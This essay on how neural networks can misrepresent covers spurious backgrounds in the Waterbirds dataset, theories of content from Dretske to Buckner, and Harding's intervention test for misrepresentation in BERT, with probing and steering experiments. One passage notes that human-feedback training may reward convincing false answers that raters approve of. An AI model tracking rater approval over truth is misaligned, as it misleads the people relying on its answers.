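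### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of training pictures with a misleading pattern in it, which they called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). A network then had to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or as a landbird. In training, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training pictures in each group:

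| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the correct label in the training data but not in general.

Sagawa and colleagues took a network that could already classify ordinary photographs and trained it on these pictures until it labelled all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% with the four groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. When they stopped after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% on new pictures and 7.1% on the training pictures, which is 4 out of 56 if the worst group was the waterbirds on land. So the network seems to have relied on the background first and learned the exceptions later, partly by memorising them.

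Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the network learns about birds as well as water. They trained a network only on pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test pictures, but 94% when they put the test birds on a plain grey background. In another experiment, they replaced the last layer of a network trained on the usual mixture with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, although the earlier layers hadn't changed.

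Some of what these networks encode about birds may come from their earlier training on ordinary photographs, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without that earlier training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the retrained networks could still depend on spurious features.

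Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Roder and Schweighofer gave the Waterbirds test to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general model that takes pictures and text. When they told it to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on the worst group. It did much worse without that instruction. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a related test that used pictures altered to contradict what one would expect to see. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Both models date from 2025, so the best current models may do better.

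### Waterbird, water, or either

Suppose one unit in the bird classifier fires at every water background and at nothing else, and its firing raises the score for "waterbird". This is a simplification, but researchers have found something close to it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of vision models and asked 16 people what one of the features responded to. Most said water, and a language model gave the same description. The language model then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would fire at different parts of a picture, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real values.

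"Water" is therefore a good description of what makes such a feature fire, but that doesn't settle whether water is also its content. The three obvious candidates for our unit's content compare as follows on the training pictures.

| Candidate content | True firings | False firings | Times it should have fired but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | 1,057 | 184 | 56 |
| water background | 1,241 | 0 | 0 |
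| waterbird or water background | 1,241 | 0 | 56 |

If the unit means "waterbird", it is right in 85% of its firings during training. On that reading, it is wrong much more often on the test pictures, because Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds. If waterbirds make up 23% of the test birds, as in training, about three in four of the unit's firings on the test pictures are false. If the unit means "water background", it is never wrong, and the mistake must be somewhere else in the network.

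### Four theories of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped, not because they thumped, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a family of theories that try to explain false thoughts in a similar way. In all of them, content depends on function, but they differ on whose function matters and how to describe it.

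According to Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, learning connects an internal state to a behaviour because of something the state indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that thing, and it misrepresents when it occurs in that thing's absence. This account fits the classifier rather well. Earlier training had probably left the classifier with units that respond to water. Training on birds then strengthened the connection from our unit to the label "waterbird" because the unit mostly fired when that label was correct. If each kind of bird had appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the unit's firing would not have helped predict the label. So the unit's function is to indicate waterbirds, and its 184 firings at landbirds are errors.

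*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) sets out a dilemma for Dretske about what "indicate" means. If a state indicates only what it goes with every time during learning, its content is definite, but it can't be wrong until learning is over, which is unrealistic because learners make mistakes all the time. Our unit would then mean "water background", the only single property present every time it fired. If indication can be less than perfect, mistakes during learning are possible, but then the unit indicates waterbirds (at 85%), water (at 100%) and many other things. To choose among these, Dretske has to rely on what explains why the connection grew, but the fact that the unit indicates water, which goes with waterbirds, also explains that.

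Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory starts from what uses a state, rather than what produces it. A state's content is the condition that had to hold for its users to succeed, in the cases that explain why those users still exist. Here the user is the last layer, and success is a correct label. When the unit fired and its push towards "waterbird" gave a correct label, there was a waterbird in the picture. Water alone wasn't enough, as the 184 landbirds show. On this theory, the unit therefore means "waterbird" even if it is unreliable. In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn of danger. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because other beavers gain from diving only when there is danger.

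Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* applies more directly to trained systems. Shea starts with a system's task functions, the outcomes it produces in a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or something similar has stabilised. On his theory, the content of an internal state depends on which of its correlations most directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. The classifier's task is to label waterbirds correctly, and the unit's correlation with water helps only because water goes with waterbirds. The correlation with waterbirds is therefore the more direct explanation, so Shea's theory also seems to favour "waterbird".

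Karen Neander focused instead on what causes a detector to fire. On her theory, the content of a perceptual state is what the detector has the function of responding to by firing. Water, not waterbirds, causes our unit to fire, so the unit means "water". Firing at a blue tarpaulin would be an error, but firing at a sparrow in front of a lake is correct. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory would give the same answer, since waterbirds fire the unit only when there is water behind them.

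### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have had this argument about frogs for decades. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it, usually a fly but possibly a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Millikan holds that the state that triggers the snap means something like "frog food", because only food helped the frog's ancestors, so the state is false of the pellet. Neander holds that it means roughly "small, dark and moving", so it is true of the pellet, and the frog is just unlucky that the pellet isn't food. The underlying objection, which a guide on PhilArchive traces to Fodor's work of 1990, is that we can't use natural selection to decide which description is right. In a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that catches such things is also catching flies, so selection would favor it under either description.

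The classifier differs from the frog in a way that helps Neander's account. The fly is itself the small dark moving thing, so it causes the frog's state whichever description we prefer. In the bird pictures, the water and the bird are different parts of the image, which Sagawa and colleagues pasted together, and the bird plays no part in making our unit fire. The unit is more like a birdwatcher who sees a pond and infers that the brown shape beside it is a duck. If the shape turned out not to be a duck, we wouldn't say that the birdwatcher was wrong about the pond.

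There is some evidence that the network works like this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its scores for a picture are close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. If that is how it reaches a label, Shea's theory may not favour "waterbird" for our unit. A good explanation of how the network succeeds would be that one part registers the background, another registers the bird, and the last layer weighs the two. In that explanation, the unit means "water" and the only false state is the output.

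The disagreement becomes sharper if we leave the unit as it is and replace the last layer with one trained to classify scenery. When the unit fires at a sparrow in front of a lake, it now contributes to a correct answer. On Millikan's theory, its content would presumably change from "waterbird" to "water", although neither its inputs nor its activation had changed. Millikan could accept this, since she thinks content depends on use. But then nobody could find out what a unit means by studying only the unit and what fires it. On Neander's theory, the content stays the same, but she would have to say that the unit was right all along and that the whole error was in how the network used it.

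### Pictures that training never included

Fodor objected to Dretske's learning period on the grounds that an unwanted cause would have triggered the state during training too. Here such a cause did occur in training, which included 184 landbirds on water, and by assumption our unit fired at all of them. A function theorist can reply, much as Dretske could about the aeroplane, that training counted against such responses, because the error score rose whenever the network mislabelled a landbird on water.

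This reply depends on the 240 mismatched pictures. Roder and Schweighofer also trained a network without them, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. In that training set every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. Training never penalized responding to water, so "waterbird", "water" and "waterbird on water" fit that training history equally well.

Suppose a second team uses the same 4,555 matching pictures to train a scenery classifier, with the label 1 for water and 0 for land. Each picture gets the same label as it did from the bird team. If both teams start from the same weights and use the pictures in the same order, they end up with identical networks. Given a sparrow in front of a lake, both networks may well output 1. That would be an error for the bird team and correct for the scenery team, only because the teams wanted the label to stand for different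 things.

Many function theorists could accept that, because a classifier, like a thermometer, can get its function from the people who made it. The objection that intentions already have content matters less for an artificial network than for a brain, since nobody denies that the bird team has intentions. But what counts as an error then depends partly on those intentions, which lie outside both the network and its training data.

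The labels also introduce a rival interpretation, that the classifier represents how a bird was labelled. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that learns to score loan applicants by matching the scores that human assessors gave to millions of earlier applicants. Its output could mean that somebody is a bad risk, or that an assessor would have called them one. Where the assessors were wrong, training rewarded the network for repeating their mistake. Likewise, if somebody had filed a photograph of a cuckoo under "gull", the bird classifier would have succeeded in training by calling the cuckoo a waterbird. On Millikan's theory as applied above, the condition for success was agreement with the label, and a waterbird was present only as often as the labels were right.

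Engineers can supply the missing corrections. Roder and Schweighofer marked roughly where the bird was in 287 pictures, trained a second network to separate birds from backgrounds, and used it to make new combinations of the two. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 92%, even though the original data contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Training on these combinations penalizes reliance on the background, but not reliance on any other property that happens to coincide with the label and that nobody has thought to separate from it.

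### One error for the whole network

Natural selection can favour animals with better hearts because hearts vary from one animal to another. Gradient descent instead trains a single network, making small changes to all its weights to reduce its overall error. It is not obvious that this gives any one unit a function of its own.

A constructed example shows what happens. Let the score for "waterbird" be *z = wu + vb*, where *u* is 1 for water and −1 for land, and *b* is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The network turns *z* into a probability *p*. Each picture then changes the two weights by

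Δ*w* = η(*y* − *p*)*u* and Δ*v* = η(*y* − *p*)*b*,

where *y* is 1 if the label is "waterbird" and 0 if it isn't, and η is a small step size. Both weights start at 0, so *p* starts at 0.5. If we add up the first changes for all 4,795 pictures, every picture raises the bird weight *v* by 0.5η. The 4,555 matching pictures raise the water weight *w* by the same amount and the 240 others lower it. The water weight therefore grows 90% as much as the bird weight, even though the bird is a perfect guide to the label and the water isn't.

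Later in training, when *v* is well above *w*, the bird term outweighs the water term for a landbird on a lake, so *p* is close to 0 and the label is right. The water unit still pushes toward the wrong label, but the correction is nearly zero because it depends on *y* − *p*, the whole network's error. Gradient descent calculates a share of the error for the unit, but that share is *w*(*y* − *p*), which is also close to zero. So the unit can keep firing at landbirds on lakes with hardly any correction, as long as something else in the network compensates. This is a problem for anyone who says that training selected against those firings.

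The usual reply is that natural selection acts on whole animals too, yet we can distinguish the function of a rabbit's heart from that of its lungs by asking what each contributed to survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a similar definition from Neander. It also reports Justin Garson's argument that a process can create functions by retaining some things and not others, even if nothing makes copies of itself. On Garson's view, connections in a network would have functions if training kept them because of what they did.

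This reply seems good enough to give the unit a function. But the unit contributed by raising the "waterbird" score when there was water in the picture. That description mentions both the bird label and the water, so we can't tell from it which one is the content.

### A network with no past

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a man. Swampman walks and talks like the original but has no evolutionary or personal history, so theories that use history to explain what thoughts are about imply that his are about nothing. The equivalent for networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match the bird classifier's weights. Ordinary copies are not a problem for these theories, because a copied file comes from the trained one much as a heart comes from earlier hearts.

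Landau and Keren report Shea's answer that a new Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he learns from the results of his actions. A random file could acquire them too if somebody went on to train it. Without that training, it would classify birds exactly as well as the original but would not represent them.

Nobody is going to find a working network by accident, so it may not matter much if we can't satisfy our intuitions about this case. It is more awkward in practice that, if content depends on history, researchers who have only the weights can't determine what a unit represents, however long they study them. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John also concludes that they would have to look at what training selected for. A reader of the dialogue rejects the whole approach, arguing that it is interesting that some process optimised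 a thing for a purpose, but that this isn't what we mean when we call a perception mistaken. People can mistake a comet for a star, though the difference never affected anybody's evolutionary fitness. Appealing to learned functions answers the comet example, since people learn to tell comets from stars, but perhaps not the general objection.

### Where error correction is heading

Buckner also ties content to learning, but to future learning instead of past learning. On his forward-looking theory, a system makes predictions, detects when they fail, and revises its representations in response. A representation's content is whatever these revisions reliably tend to make it track better. A child who calls a wax apple an apple, bites it and becomes more careful has a concept of apples, because such corrections tend to make the concept track apples better.

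The theory avoids several of the problems above. It doesn't require learning to stop at a particular time, and Buckner cites studies of expertise in which people go on improving for decades. It allows for error both during and after learning. It should also handle Swampman, because he will correct his mistakes as the original would have.

For the bird classifier, the answer depends on which errors it will make. With balanced pictures, correction moves it towards the bird, as the rise to 92.9% shows. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports similar evidence for models that answer questions about pictures. The best of 15 models scored 37.1% on a test with 124 kinds of spurious correlation, though the scores are low partly because the questions came from mistakes that one such model had made. Further training on made-up examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and apparently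 helped even on kinds that the training hadn't covered. But if the bird classifier is given only matching pictures, it can rely on water without making errors, so nothing would move it towards the bird. Buckner appeals to the most likely stable future, which for a commercial model may depend on what its owners decide to do with it.

Buckner's theory has two further limits when applied to the water unit. It assigns contents at the level of the whole agent, and the retraining by Kirichenko and colleagues illustrates why that may be necessary. The retraining made the network's labels track waterbirds more reliably but left every earlier unit unchanged. Error correction therefore supports "waterbird" as the content of the output but provides little evidence about the content of the water unit. The theory also requires that the system detect its own errors, but the bird classifier is corrected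 by labels that people supply, and it gets no corrections after training.

### Correct continuations of false sentences

The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for giving a high probability to the next word in human-written texts. Suppose a flat-earth pamphlet breaks off at "which proves that the earth is". A good model will continue with "flat". Is that an error by the standard the model was trained to meet, or only by ours?

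What is true and what a text says next usually go together, like waterbirds and water. False sentences are the exceptions, like landbirds on water. When the bird classifier was trained on those exceptions, the label corrected it towards the bird. When a language model is trained on a false sentence, the next word corrects it towards what the writer wrote, never towards the truth instead. If training fixes the function of the output, then "flat" in a false sentence means something like "the next word is 'flat'", and it is correct.

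Some states inside the model may still be about the earth. Much of what people write is accurate, so a model that kept track of the facts would predict it better. Millikan or Shea could say that some internal states have the function of tracking those facts, because the states improved prediction by doing so. Such a state could be right about the earth even when the output followed the pamphlet.

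Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that later training gives some models a standard of correctness that involves the world. They ask how the states of a system that has only processed text could be about anything, apart from the meanings readers give them. Their answer relies especially on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people mark down false answers, training retains whatever in the model helps it answer truly, which gives the model the kind of history its states need to be about the world. They don't claim that such a model understands anything, and they deny that it would need a body or pictures to have such states.

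The argument fits the view that a trait's function depends more on recent selection than on ancient selection. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they no longer have the function of flight. Similarly, a state that first helped a model continue pamphlets might now have the function of helping it answer questions correctly.

One objection is that people reward the answers they believe, so a convincing false answer earns the same reward as a true one. The training history therefore fits "what the raters would approve of" better than "what is so". SmartCredit has the same problem, and human feedback doesn't remove it. Landau and Keren, who discuss large models in general, ask researchers to identify the particular states that carry content and show how each contributes to the model's successes and failures. An argument from training history can't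 do this by itself.

Even if human feedback makes truth part of the standard, it doesn't make every false sentence an error. If a user asks the model to continue the pamphlet in the same style, the people who compare answers would presumably prefer the one that says "flat", but they would prefer "round" if the user asks what shape the earth is. The same weights produce both answers, and whether "flat" is an error depends on the request. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-Thinking had to disregard the water only because Roder and Schweighofer told it to.

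## A grammar error in BERT: correcting an activation to see whether it was wrong

Researchers can correct a single activation while a network processes an input, without changing the weights as training does. If the network then gives a better answer, that is some evidence that the activation was wrong. Unlike the theories of function, this test doesn't require knowing how the network was trained.

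The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a test of this kind and illustrates it with BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. Suppose somebody trains BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". That would explain the answer, since a second verb straight after "danced" would make the sentence ungrammatical. BERT's mistake is imaginary, and Harding describes how to test the explanation but doesn't run the test. Harding also notes that the explanation doesn't have to be true, or even plausible, to serve as an example.

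### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding splits the network at a chosen layer. The earlier layers turn a sentence *s* into a list of activations *h(s)*, and the later layers turn that list into an answer. The researcher also specifies a task, which is a set of sentences and a measure of how good each answer is. Harding gives three criteria for whether the layer represents a property, such as a word's part of speech: the activations carry information about the property (information), the network uses that information to perform the task (use), and an activation could in principle be wrong about the property (misrepresentation). These closely resemble the conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Harding offers the criteria as components that different theories of content can share, not as a complete theory.

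To test whether activations carry information about a property, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information.

Use and misrepresentation are harder to test because they depend on how the later layers read the activations. Those layers do arithmetic on all the activations, and no single number has to represent "waltzes is a verb". Harding therefore uses probes as substitutes for the later layers. Nobody knows which probe reads the activations as those layers do, so the researcher trains several and requires an intervention to have the intended effect on all of them. Harding suggests using only simple probes, since a powerful one might compute the part of speech itself.

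### How to change one property and leave the rest alone

An intervention *a* replaces the activations *h* with new ones, *a(h)*. A probe *g* gives each possible label a probability, and its entropy *H* measures how uncertain it is. Entropy is highest when the probe gives every label the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution *g* is from a target distribution *p*:

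D(p ‖ g) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z) / g(z)],

where the sum runs over the labels *z*. It is zero when the two distributions match. With these measures, Harding defines three interventions and a control condition that all three must meet.

| Name | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| ablate | every probe for the property becomes less certain | H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) |
| modify | every probe for the property moves towards a chosen distribution q | D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)) |
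| correct | the same as modify, with the true distribution p as the target | D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)) |
| control | probes g′ for all other properties barely change | D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0 |

Ablation tests whether the network uses the information. It does if ablating the information makes the answer worse "in an expected way". For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. After a researcher ablates the information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should be about equally likely. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer might be worse, but the change would have nothing to do with grammatical number.

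An activation misrepresents a property if correcting the activation improves the model's answer in an expected way. This test distinguishes a false representation from a missing one, because a layer that carried no information about parts of speech couldn't misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes".

A simpler method would be to copy in the activations from a sentence where "waltzes" is obviously a noun. Harding objects that this assumes the copied activations represent their own sentence correctly, which nobody has yet shown.

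### The test on "waltzes", with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher trains three part-of-speech probes on one of BERT's layers, and a fourth probe that classifies "waltzes" as singular or plural. The researcher then shifts the activations to make "waltzes" look more like a noun. The true distribution assigns "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to "noun".

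| | Before | After | Divergence from the truth, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A, "noun" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.32 → 0.32 |
| Probe B, "noun" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.32 → 0.51 |
| Probe C, "noun" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 → 1.00 |
| Number probe, "plural" | 0.95 | 0.94 | not a target |
| BERT's answer, "grammatical" | 0.30 | 0.85 | not a target |

The predictions of all three part-of-speech probes move towards the correct part of speech. The number probe's predictions before and after the shift differ by only about 0.001 bits, so the shift meets the control condition for number. BERT now accepts the sentence. By Harding's definition, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes".

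Two variations show why the test has so many conditions. If probe C had fallen to 0.20, the shift would not have been a correction, and a failure to improve BERT's answer would prove little, because the later layers might use the activations as probe C does. In the second variation, A, B and C improve as in the table, but a probe's probability that "danced" is a verb falls from 97% to 60%, a divergence of 0.56 bits. BERT might then accept the sentence because of that change.

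Nobody can train probes for every other property, so the researcher has to choose which ones to hold fixed. Harding recommends including any property that features in a plausible explanation of the network's behaviour, and comparing the side effects with those of random shifts. In the last layer, BERT's own classifier is in effect a probe for "grammatical", because it computes the answer directly from the activations. The researcher can't hold its output fixed, because then the answer could never improve. But when its output is free to change, almost any wrong answer can be corrected by pushing the activations towards the right one, whatever they meant before. A correction is therefore more informative in an earlier layer. However, Harding notes that interventions are harder to interpret the further a layer is from the output, because later layers may compensate for them or respond strangely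 to unusual activations.

### Erasing and correcting grammar in real networks

Several experiments come close to parts of this test. Most use subject–verb agreement, because the right answer is clear and depends on a single property.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence one word at a time. The model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when other nouns stood between the verb and its subject. Probes for grammatical number were less accurate on sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb, and this gap was present from the subject onwards, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the probes' predictions slightly towards the correct number, and let it continue.

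Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The first is a net gain of only three sentences out of 41, and the second is a net gain of 18 out of 369. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and after the nudge it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Harding counts this method as an approximation of the correct intervention, though one that relies on a single probe for each set of activations. Giulianelli and colleagues checked that the model's predictions for other words hardly changed, but they didn't hold probes for other properties fixed.

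Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tried something like the ablate intervention on BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They used concept erasure, removing one direction after another until no linear probe could find number. BERT then got worse at agreement, so it had been using the information. Removing number from the subject made agreement worse only up to layer 8 of 12, and removing it from the verb's position did so only after layer 9, which suggests that the information had moved from the subject to the verb's position in between.

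They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Removing the directions learned from verbs did no harm when applied to nouns, and vice versa. So if a researcher tried to correct a noun's activation with probes trained on verbs, the answer would probably stay the same, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the activation had been right.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to the "waltzes" case. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy" with "is" or "are". The correct answer is "is", because the blank lies outside the clause "the officers love" and the verb agrees with "skater". If BERT's activation at the blank represented the blank as inside the clause, that would explain why BERT chose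 "are".

Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to find eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They pushed the activation at the blank along these directions, either towards "inside", which is false of the blank, or towards "outside", which is true. BERT had given the wrong verb an average probability of 8%. Pushing towards "inside" raised this by up to 14 percentage points, while pushing towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2, perhaps because there was little error to remove. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, pushing towards "outside" lowered that verb's probability by up to 16 points.

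The changes also followed the expected pattern. The pushes made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause, and pushes in random directions didn't produce the same pattern. Probes could decode the clause boundary from every layer, but changing it had the expected effect only in the middle layers. Without the intervention, a researcher might have blamed the error on a false activation in a layer where the clause information didn't affect the answer.

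The result is good evidence that BERT uses clause boundaries, but weaker evidence that any particular activation was wrong about a boundary. The true push moved every activation further towards "outside", including those already on that side, and made this part of the activation four times as strong. In some of the repaired sentences, the activation may already have been right but too weak to determine the verb.

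### Repairing an activation that was already right

An experiment in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) suggests that this happens often. The researchers gave language models a list that paired nouns with action words, followed by irrelevant text, and then asked which action word went with one of the nouns. The pairs were random each time, so a model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training. The researchers trained a probe to read the right action word from the model's activations. Averaged across 14 models, the probe picked the right word on about 32% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the list.

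They then tried to repair the mistakes of eight models with 1.4 to 14 billion parameters, this time with six pairs in the list. They pushed the activations away from the word the model had given and towards the right one. This repaired 18% to 100% of the mistakes, depending on the model, and didn't spoil any correct answers. In a second version, they pushed towards whatever word the probe had read, without using the right answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in Pythia-1.4B, which went from 32.3% to 75.2%. Pushes of the same size in random directions repaired only 2% to 18% of the mistakes.

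In Pythia-1.4B, the second version corrected 67% of the mistakes. It pushed the activation toward the probe's own reading, so in those cases the activation presumably already indicated the right word, although the model output a different one. Pushing the activation further in that direction improved the answer and presumably brought the probe's reading still closer to the truth. Harding's definition therefore seems to count the activation as a misrepresentation, even though the reading of the probe that stands in for the later layers was already correct.

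The definition could also require that the probes favour a false label before the correction. That seems sensible and would not affect the "waltzes" example. But it makes the result depend more on whether the probes read the activation as the later layers do. If they don't, the activation may have been false for the later layers and true only for the probe. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the models' outputs were no less sensitive to the relevant direction when the models answered wrongly, so the later layers could apparently still detect it. The researchers don't know why the models didn't use it.

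Addition gives an even clearer conflict between probes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on a model's activations while it added three-digit numbers. One probe could decode the correct sum and another could decode the answer the model was about to give, even when the two differed. If the model usually adds correctly, the second probe will also predict the correct sum well. The researcher then has two probes that work as stand-ins for the later layers, but when the model makes a mistake, the activation is true according to the first probe and false according to the second. Sun and colleagues corrected mistakes by prompting the model to redo the steps that a probe had flagged, so their experiment doesn't show what correcting the activation would have done.

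Corrections don't always work. Even with the right word as the target, the push repaired only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's mistakes. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which similar interventions failed, one on made-up facts and one on a clinical task. *Legible Failures* covers only one artificial task with one-word answers.

Another apparent failure may not be evidence against Harding's test. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that detects from a model's activations whether the model's written reasoning contains an error. Steering the model away from the "error" direction brought modest gains at best, and replacing the activations destroyed accuracy. The paper concludes that the signal reflects how well the reasoning went, and that changing it doesn't redirect the reasoning. But if the reasoning did contain an error,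 the signal was true, and steering away from it made the signal less accurate. That isn't a correct intervention in Harding's sense, so there was little reason to expect it to help.

### "Verb", or "verb or verb-like noun"?

Suppose BERT produces the same kind of activation for verbs and for nouns that look like verbs. The activation is false of the noun "waltzes" if it means "verb" (the error reading), but true if it means "verb or verb-like noun" (the disjunctive reading). A researcher can run Harding's test with either label.

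If the label is "verb or verb-like noun", the true answer for "waltzes" is yes, and a probe trained on that label might already give it a probability of 0.95. The divergence from the truth is then only 0.07 bits, which leaves almost nothing to correct, and pushing the activation further would do little to make BERT accept the sentence. BERT's answer is still wrong even though every activation the researcher has tested is right.

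The error reading is better here because it explains the failure. A verb in that position would be ungrammatical, so the later layers applied a good rule to false information. The error reading also explains why the same activation helps BERT in most sentences, where the word is a verb.

But someone who prefers the disjunctive reading can also explain the failure, by saying that the later layers wrongly treat every verb-like noun as a verb. This explanation predicts that the correction will work, because changing the activation stops the later layers from applying their rule for verbs. Suppose a thermometer sends the number 68, in Fahrenheit, to a heater that works in Celsius. The heater treats it as 68°C and stays off, even though the room should be warmer. Changing the number to 20 would make the heater work properly, but the thermometer was never wrong. Likewise, correcting an answer by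 changing an activation doesn't show whether the fault was in the activation or in how the later layers used it.

The control condition adds a further problem, because it requires the correction to leave all other properties unchanged, including "verb or verb-like noun". If BERT produces the same activation for verbs and verb-like nouns, the probes for "verb" and "verb or verb-like noun" will measure nearly the same thing. A shift that made "waltzes" look like an ordinary noun might then lower the probability of "verb or verb-like noun" from 0.9 to 0.2, a divergence of about 1.65 bits. The researcher could no longer claim to have changed only the part of speech.

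Harding allows that in cases like this, where researchers can't change one property without changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. The test therefore can't settle the question in the cases that create the disjunction problem. It could distinguish the two readings only if BERT also encoded the difference between verbs and verb-like nouns, so that a correction could change one label and leave the other alone.

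### Who decides what counts as an improvement?

The researcher supplies both the true labels and the measure of success, so whether the activation counts as wrong depends on what people want from the network, as it did with the bird and scenery teams. Suppose a psychologist wants BERT to predict which sentences make hurried readers stumble, and many such readers first take "waltzes" for a verb. Rejecting the sentence is then the right answer. If the property is "how a hurried reader first takes the word", the true label is "verb", so the activation is right too.

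Harding specifies the task to avoid the question of how a model's states come to be about anything without human interpretation. Researchers who know which properties interest them need a way to find and change the relevant states, whatever the answer. A theory of content could specify the task instead. Under Shea's account of task functions, for instance, what training stabilised would determine the task. The test would then have the strengths and weaknesses of that theory.

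The test therefore does borrow its standard of error from the researcher, but the researcher doesn't decide the result. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the property and knew the right verbs, yet their corrections had the expected effect only in the middle layers. If correcting an activation for part of speech had no effect on BERT's answer about "waltzes", that would be evidence against the researcher's explanation, at least for that layer. So the test can count against an explanation that mentions an error, but it can't establish that the activation had the narrow content the explanation assumes.

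### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) accepts something close to Harding's first two criteria but drops the third. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

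Yetman's main argument uses an accurate map of Toronto. The map helps you find your way if you line it up properly with a compass, but it reliably gets you lost if you always line it up backwards. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who uses only highways as well as a perfect map would. So a representation can be false without causing failure, and failure can have other causes. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that there is no need for a criterion about misrepresentation. Knowledge also supports this conclusion, since it seems to be a kind of representation but nobody can know something false.

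This is a good argument against inferring misrepresentation from failure, and the experiment with paired words supports it. It also counts against what Harding (2023) wrote in the first version of the paper, that it is "precisely misrepresentation" that explains a model's failure on an input. In the later version, Harding says only that misrepresentation is one source of failure. But neither the maps nor the example of knowledge shows that a representation could be incapable of error. Yetman's second map is wrong about most of Toronto, so the example assumes that maps can be wrong. And a person who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false if the rain had stopped.

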